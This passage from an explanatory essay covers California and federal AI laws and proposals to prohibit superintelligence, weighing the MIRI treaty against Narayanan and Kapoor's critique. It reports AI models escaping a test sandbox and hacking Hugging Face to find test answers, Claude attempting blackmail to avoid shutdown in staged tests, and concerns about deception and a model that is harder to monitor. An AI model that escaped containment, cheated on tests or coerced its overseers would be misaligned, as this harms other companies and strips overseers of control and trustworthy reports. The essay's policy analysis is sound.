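| Compute threshold | 10²⁶, plus $100 million cost | 10²⁶ | 10²⁶ | 10²⁵, or designation |
| Yearly independent audit | Required | Optional | Optional | Not required by the Act |
| Can it stop a release? | Yes, if the risk is unreasonable | No | No | The Commission can restrict or withdraw a model |
| Status in December 2026 | Vetoed in 2024 | In force since January 2026 | Takes effect in January 2027 | In force since August 2025; fines possible since August 2026 |

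The two state laws therefore do not cap what a model can do. A company could publish an alarming risk assessment and release the model the next day. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, defends this approach as a first step, because disclosure gives legislators evidence for better rules later. That depends on the laws requiring companies to disclose the information legislators need.

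### The hack that California's law missed

In July 2026 OpenAI revealed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that OpenAI was testing how well the models could hack and had switched off their usual safeguards. The models found a previously unknown flaw in the one service that connected their test environment to the outside, reached the internet, and broke into Hugging Face to look for the answers to the test.

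SB 53 requires developers to report critical safety incidents within 15 days, but a state official told a hearing in August that the hack "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local. The law covers a short list of incidents and excludes this kind of safety evaluation. The public learned about the hack because the two companies chose to disclose it.

Wiener told Mission Local that SB 1047 would have covered the hack. He has a good case, because the bill's reporting duty applied to models acting in ways no user had requested and had no exception for tests. OpenAI could still have argued that stealing test answers did not raise the risk of a critical harm. The bill's required security measures and audits might have helped, but its ban on risky models would not have, because it allowed developers to use them for reasonable evaluation.

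The hack is awkward for Ng's position too, because it involved no customer and no application. One could call an internal test a use, but regulating that use means regulating the developer. The hack also counts against Newsom's emphasis on small models, at least so far, because SB 53 let OpenAI off through its narrow definition of an incident, not its compute threshold. Legislators can change that definition without settling the argument about thresholds.

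In August, OpenAI also asked California to strengthen SB 53, which it had once opposed (Constantin, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, 2026). Attorney General Rob Bonta opened a formal investigation that month and served OpenAI with a subpoena on 29 September (California Department of Justice, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the state assembly's privacy committee, said at the August hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying" with SB 53.

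### Washington's attempts to override the states

The Trump administration has tried to stop states from regulating AI. In 2025 Congress considered a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws but dropped it. That December, Trump ordered the creation of a task force to challenge such laws in court and threatened to withhold some federal funds from states that passed burdensome ones. An executive order can't cancel a state law by itself, so SB 53 remains in force.

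Congress could override it. In June 2026, Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft House bill. It would require large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks, and would bar states for three years from enforcing laws aimed at AI model development, according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that a safety group thought the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

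A Senate draft from September goes further in both preempting state laws and regulating AI companies. According to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), it would override state AI laws, but also give AI companies a duty of care and let the federal government block unsafe models. Neither draft has become law. If the Senate version did, California would lose its disclosure law and the country would get something closer to the bill Newsom vetoed.

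## Calls to prohibit superintelligence

The Senate draft would let officials block an unsafe model after a company has built it. Some scientists and politicians want to stop companies from building *superintelligence*, which they usually define as AI that is much better than people at all cognitive tasks. No model now on sale is that good, but several leading companies say they intend to build one.

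A ban on superintelligence would be the broadest capability limit, because it would cap overall ability instead of one skill such as hacking.

### The argument for not building it

Laws against phishing or sexual deepfakes punish users, which makes sense when the tool does what its user wants. But if an AI system pursues an aim that nobody gave it, no user is guilty, and longer prison sentences won't change what the system does.

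Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, make the fullest recent case for a halt. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit that has warned about superintelligence for two decades. Their argument runs roughly like this:

1. If development continues, somebody will build AI that outperforms people at nearly every cognitive task and pursues long-term goals by itself.
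2. Nobody knows how to make sure that such a system has the goals its developer intended.
3. With the wrong goals, it could permanently take control away from people, and perhaps kill them all.
4. Measures that start working only after somebody has built it would come too late.
5. Nobody can tell beforehand which model will be the first dangerous one.
6. So governments should halt development well before that point, until researchers can control what they build.

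The claim about goals is based on how companies make models. They adjust billions of weights until the model behaves well in training, rather than writing its goals in code. Nobody can read the model's goals off those weights or be sure how it will behave in a new situation. Scher and colleagues point out that developers still can't reliably prevent jailbreaks or stop models from cheating on tests, which should be much easier than controlling a model's goals.

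The claim that later measures come too late follows from the other claims. There is no criminal to deter, refusal training works only if the developer can shape the system's behaviour, and human defenders would face an opponent better than they are at finding gaps.

Critics dispute nearly all of these claims. Narayanan and Kapoor, who call AI a normal technology, doubt that superintelligence is a coherent idea and think ordinary controls can keep a capable system from gaining power. The claim that AI capabilities are unpredictable is harder to reject after Mythos Preview became skilled at hacking without its developers planning it.

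The argument for prohibiting superintelligence does not depend on it arriving soon. *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* (Williams, 2026) describes the stronger view of many AI safety researchers, who expect AI to automate its own development within a few years, become superintelligent soon afterwards and then transform the world very quickly. If superintelligence takes thirty years instead, the danger could be just as real, but governments would have less reason to act now.

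Scher and colleagues think a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, is enough to justify prohibiting superintelligence. They cite a 2023 survey in which 38% of AI researchers put the chance of such an outcome at 10% or more if AI comes to outperform people at everything.

### A statement and a bill

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, published an open letter asking AI companies to pause the training of models more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. No leading company paused. In October 2025 the institute published a much shorter text, the Statement on Superintelligence. The Statement calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until most scientists agree that it can be built safely and kept under control, and the public strongly supports building it.

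The signatories include five Nobel laureates, religious leaders and politicians from the left and the right, according to the Center for AI Safety. The Future of Life Institute has since counted more than 71,000 signatures.

The condition about public support is more unusual. Even if every scientist agreed that a superintelligence would be safe, the ban would remain until the public supported building it. This is reasonable, because even a perfectly obedient superintelligence could put millions of people out of work or give its owner enormous power. But the Statement doesn't specify how anyone would measure consensus or support, or who would enforce the ban.

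In *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, thezvi reports that the organisers' own polling found 64% of Americans in agreement and 5% in favour of carrying on as now. A poll by campaigners deserves some suspicion. It is also easy to agree that nobody should build something dangerous until it is safe, so the result is weak evidence of whether people would accept inspections or a ban on research. Still, the gap is very large, and public worry has probably grown since. On 9 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, announced that he had resigned because he thought AI could cause human extinction. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #81*, describe a surge of public attention in the following days.

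Two weeks later, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled a bill to ban superintelligence "permanently," according to the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*. The bill would also pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency had written safety rules. People who broke the ban could go to prison for up to 20 years, and the government could dissolve their companies.

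*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, by Sanders and Casar, defines superintelligence much more broadly than usual. It includes any system that can "match or exceed" human performance across "a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to do so. A prosecutor could argue that this covers chatbots already on sale. According to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), the bill would also ban systems with "precursor" traits, including the ability to deceive people. Any model that can write a convincing phishing email has that ability. Casar says the bill would not pause all AI, but its definitions would have to be clearer for anyone to be sure which models it would allow.

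### MIRI's draft treaty

Scher and colleagues wrote a draft treaty that uses numerical limits instead of the vague word "superintelligence". It would prohibit using more than 10²⁴ operations to train a model. Training runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations would require approval and monitoring, and smaller runs would be unrestricted.

These limits are strict. The ban would start at a hundredth of SB 1047's threshold, and SB 1047 didn't ban models for exceeding it. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train, so the treaty would ban training another like it. The DNA model Evo 2 took more than 2 × 10²⁴ and would need an exemption. The treaty would allow exemptions for safe, specialised systems such as self-driving cars, and people could keep using existing models.

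Governments would enforce the limits by watching chips. Frontier training takes thousands of specialised AI chips, which few companies can make. Intelligence agencies and police would look for existing chips by checking sales records, electricity use and tips from whistleblowers. Any set of chips with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100s, worth about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be kept at a monitored site. Inspectors would need constant physical access to these sites until engineers developed chips that could report reliably on their own use.

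The limit is low to make it hard for a small hidden cluster to break the ban, though such a cluster could still break the monitoring rule. In training, an H100 manages very roughly 5 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, so sixteen of them would reach 10²² operations in about two weeks but would need about four years to reach 10²⁴.

The treaty would also restrict research, which Scher and colleagues admit is "normally a bad idea". At the rate they cite for improvement in training methods, a model that takes 10²⁴ operations to train now would take 10²² in a little over four years, and developers would not have to report it. Governments would then have to monitor ordinary computers or give up on enforcement. A single discovery can also speed up progress. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, equaled about two years of normal improvement.

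The United States and China would run the treaty together at first and bring in other countries. They would lift the restrictions once researchers had been solving alignment problems for years, which might take decades.

### Keeping three traits apart

In *Keep the Future Human* (2023), the physicist Anthony Aguirre, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, argues that the danger comes from systems that are highly autonomous, general and intelligent at once. A chess program is intelligent but narrow, and a self-driving car is autonomous but only drives. A chatbot that answers questions on any subject, but only when asked, is general and intelligent but not very autonomous. People can control all of these, and Aguirre wants companies to build more tools of this kind.

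He would still cap computation. Owners of large computing systems would report their use to a new international agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, and their chips would also send it data. Signatories would agree on a limit, which the agency could lower as algorithms improved. Countries that stayed out would lose access to the best chips.

Yoshua Bengio, the Canadian computer scientist who chairs the International AI Safety Report, is working on a similar separation as a design measure. Fortune (2026) describes his plan for a core model with "no agenda at all" that only makes honest predictions about the world. Other systems could use it to check what more autonomous AI is about to do.

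Both ideas face the problem that autonomy is easy to add and profitable. A developer can turn a question-answering model into an agent by connecting it to other software and letting it work through a task step by step. Bengio says companies invest in agents because "that's where they can make the fast buck". A rule against the combination would therefore have to cover how companies use a model as well as how they train it.

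| Proposal | What it would stop | How officials would check | When it would end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statement on Superintelligence | Developing superintelligence | Not specified | After scientific consensus and public support |
| Sanders–Casar bill | Superintelligence, and for now other advanced AI | A new federal agency | The pause ends once rules exist; the ban is permanent |
| MIRI draft treaty | Training above 10²⁴ operations, and related research | Chip tracking, inspections, interviews | After years of success in alignment |
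| Aguirre | Combining the three traits; computation above an agreed limit | Reports from owners and chips to an international agency | No set date |

### Slowing down and walking out

In September 2026 the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI also said that development should slow down. According to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026), Anthropic's Dario Amodei thinks countries could most easily agree to ban obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons. Shared testing before release would be harder to agree on, and a "speed limit" on *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI systems develop better versions of themselves, would be harder still. He compared the speed limit to Cold War treaties that capped missiles but left each side able to deter the other.

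A slowdown is far less restrictive than a prohibition. ABC News' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026) reports that OpenAI's Sam Altman said progress would still be rapid, only slower than it could be, while Meta's Mark Zuckerberg opposed a coordinated slowdown altogether. The companies could slow down today without permission, but each fears losing to the others.

On 8 October, Bengio (2026) published an appeal headlined "If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies" in the newsletter Transformer. He addressed it to the researchers he had trained and those who had learned from his work. He admitted that he had long believed what he needed to believe to keep doing work he loved.

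His appeal targets frontier AI researchers, who are scarcer than chips. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people can do this research, so a large walkout could slow it without a treaty. The risk is that the most careful people would leave first and the companies would carry on with less careful ones. Days later, Bengio also joined Geoffrey Hinton and some 400 other scientists in calling for an international regulator, according to Nichols (2026), in *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for international AI regulator*.

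### Intelligence and power

In a 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that this debate starts from the wrong concept and that what matters is power, the ability to change one's surroundings. Modern people have much the same brains as their distant ancestors, but their tools and knowledge let them alter the climate. AI adds to those tools, so the fair comparison is between AI alone and people using AI. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI alone to be far ahead of people using AI only in a few areas, such as chess, where speed matters most.

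They make two testable predictions, that AI will not do much better than trained people at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. In Heiding and colleagues' small phishing experiment, AI did no better than human experts, which fits the prediction about persuasion.

Their argument about control rests on more than those predictions. MIRI assumes that a very capable system will gain power, and concludes that the outcome depends entirely on its goals. Narayanan and Kapoor would keep it from gaining that power. They list familiar engineering methods, such as audits, continuous monitoring, automatic cut-offs and giving each system only the access it needs. For example, a company might let an agent prepare payments but require a clerk to approve any above $1,000. This limits the damage even if the agent's goals are wrong.

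They also expect organisations to filter out bad systems before trusting them with anything important. For example, a robot that stole paperclips because its owner had asked for some "as quickly as possible" would never be put in charge of a factory. But a cleverer system might behave well until it had enough power to stop pretending. They call this deception an engineering problem, and expect better AI to help detect it.

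Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that further research might show that the danger was zero all along. They compare it to the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, before later measurements ruled out an impact. Observing an asteroid doesn't increase the danger, but much of the evidence about very capable AI will come from building more capable AI, so waiting for better measurements is itself risky.

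### Social technologies and the firms behind them

In a 2025 article in *Science*, Henry Farrell, Alison Gopnik, Cosma Shalizi and James Evans argue that large models are best understood as *cultural and social technologies*, like writing, markets and bureaucracies, rather than as agents. A market price condenses what many buyers and sellers know, and a language model similarly reorganises what many people have written. On this view, the important questions are who benefits, who loses and which institutions should govern the technology.

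This fits a chatbot that summarises documents better than it fits an agent that breaks into a computer. It also doesn't rule out harm that nobody chose. The Dutch tax office ruined thousands of honest parents, though no official set out to do so. A bureaucracy at least consists of people, who can refuse an order or talk to a journalist, and replacing them with agents would remove that protection.

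The 2023 pause letter cited "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", a paper on the risks of language models by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and others. They publicly rejected the letter, arguing that the harms of AI come from the people and corporations that deploy it, and asked for transparency, accountability and better protection for workers. Their view fits most of the earlier cases well, since X chose to launch Grok's image feature and Character.AI chose how its chatbots behaved.

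The argument for prohibition also has a gap, because an AI system still has an owner even when no user is at fault. The law makes the keeper of a tiger pay for harm the tiger causes, even if the keeper was careful, and it could hold the owner of an AI agent liable in the same way. This would probably work for harms such as a hacked company or a lost payment. It would not work if the damage exceeded what the owner could pay or if nobody survived to sue.

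Other critics think talk of superintelligence helps the companies. O'Sullivan (2025), in *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, says technology leaders present it as inevitable and themselves as the only people who can make it safe. Sinha (2026), in *Artificial or ‘Super Intelligent’?*, thinks such language misdirects public concern and lawmaking. This criticism suits executives but applies poorly to the Statement, because its signatories say superintelligence is avoidable and want to stop the companies from building it.

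### What happened in 2026

*Professor Yoshua Bengio’s speech at the UN Security Council*, given on 23 September, said that AI agents from leading companies had recently acted "against instructions", including by launching cyberattacks. OpenAI's models did this in July, when they broke into Hugging Face during a test.

Both sides can cite the break-in as evidence. The models were looking for test answers, not pursuing some alien purpose, much like the robot that steals paperclips. Better isolation of the test environment, an ordinary security measure, would probably have prevented the break-in. But Narayanan and Kapoor expect a badly behaved system to fail early, where it can do little damage, and these models failed early and still attacked another company. Organisations that test a product before buying it cannot protect anyone from what happens inside the developer's laboratory.

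Fortune mentions that in some test scenarios, Anthropic's Claude tried to blackmail the engineers overseeing it to avoid being shut down. Staged scenarios can show that a model is capable of such behaviour, but not how often it would occur in normal use. Hiscott and Hendrycks also report concern that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September, is harder to monitor for such behaviour. That is a bad sign for the hope that better AI will make deception easier to catch, though Astra is only one model.

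AI capabilities have grown quickly in hacking and in other areas. In *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), Narayanan accepts that AI is advancing very rapidly in software engineering and AI research. He and Kapoor don't think this refutes their view of AI as "normal technology", because they expect AI's effects to depend on adoption, which is slower. They explain in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) that "normal" does not mean mundane or predictable.

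Decent evidence suggests that adoption is slow. Their original essay cites an August 2024 survey in which 40% of American adults had used generative AI, but it accounted for at most 3.5% of working hours. They also note that most software used for serious decisions about people relies on decades-old statistics, which fits the Dutch tax office's scorecard. Amsterdam tested a newer model and dropped it when it failed, much as they would predict. Grok's image feature is a counterexample, since people used it to make millions of pictures within days.

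Slow adoption of AI in hospitals and tax offices does little to reduce the risk from superintelligence. An AI company can use a new model for its own research as soon as training ends, without having to persuade customers or satisfy a regulator. If AI does speed up its own development, that will happen in the AI industry, which adopts AI faster than any other.

Narayanan says his framework is correct "unless and until" there is a discontinuity, for example through recursive self-improvement, though he isn't very worried about one. The disagreement is therefore partly about whether a discontinuity is likely and whether governments should act before they see one. The MIRI researchers reply that by the time anyone sees it, a halt may no longer be possible.

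### Cheating and coercion

A ban that only careful countries obey would achieve little. Scher and colleagues estimate that if only the United States stopped, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If only the United States and China stopped, the next competitor might take a couple of years to catch up. President Trump told the United Nations in September that "whoever wins superintelligence wins" and rejected what he called a "globalist scheme to control" AI.

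Supporters of a prohibition reply that nobody wins a race to build something that nobody can control. A government that believed this would have no reason to cheat, but governments may not believe it, or may think that only their rivals would lose control. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 treaty against biological weapons and then secretly ran the largest biological weapons programme in history. The treaty had no inspections, so this case supports MIRI's insistence on them.

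Inspecting chips looks feasible, at least for large clusters, but policing research looks much harder. Governments would interview researchers and rely on whistleblowers, but ideas are easy to hide. The treaty could also fail if someone found a way to build AI with far less computation.

It may already be late for this treaty. In 2025 Scher and colleagues thought it would be enough if governments adopted it immediately. But they warned that once a company has trained a model that can cause a catastrophe or substantially automate AI research, governments must control how people run models as well as how companies train them. Those controls would require much more intrusive inspections. AI has since become better at research and hacking, which makes it more likely that governments would need them.

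If a country openly broke the treaty, the others would start with diplomacy and sanctions, then move to "other means at their disposal". Scher and colleagues compare this to past interventions against countries that broke arms-control agreements. Such interventions have included bombing, as when Israel destroyed an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981. The two countries that matter most both have nuclear weapons, so nobody could safely bomb their data centres.

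Tracking researchers and inspecting computers would also be useful to an authoritarian government. Scher and colleagues accept this but think the present course is worse, because a company that built an obedient superintelligence might leave one to ten people in control of it. Narayanan and Kapoor also fear concentrated power, but they instead want many developers and widely available models. They admit that this would make a superintelligence harder to control if they turned out to be wrong about it.

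They would rather build resilience than halt development. MIRI answers that some attacks, perhaps with biological weapons, will always take fewer resources than the defence, and that defenders need time even where they have the advantage. The flaws that Mythos Preview found were patched slowly, which supports the point about time.

### What a halt would cost

Even a successful halt would delay medicines and other benefits, perhaps for decades. About 60 million people die each year. If superintelligence would prevent a tenth of those deaths, a 20-year delay would result in 120 million deaths that it could have prevented. Extinction would kill about 8 billion people, so the halt would save more lives than it lost if it lowered the chance of extinction by more than 1.5 percentage points. If superintelligence would prevent half of all deaths, the threshold would be 7.5 points. This estimate counts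 only people alive today and assumes that existing and specialised AI could not deliver the same medicines.

A person who accepts MIRI's 10% estimate should therefore favour even a halt that is only partly effective, unless they expect extraordinary benefits from superintelligence. Narayanan and Kapoor reject the calculation because they think the estimate has no sound basis. There are no past cases of superintelligence from which to calculate the risk, as insurers do with car accidents. The two also argue that a liberal state should not restrict people's freedom based on a controversial belief that reasonable people can reject.

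That principle is a good reason to be careful about banning research. It is a weaker defence of the companies, because they are also acting on the controversial belief that they can control what they build, and everyone else would share the consequences if they were wrong.
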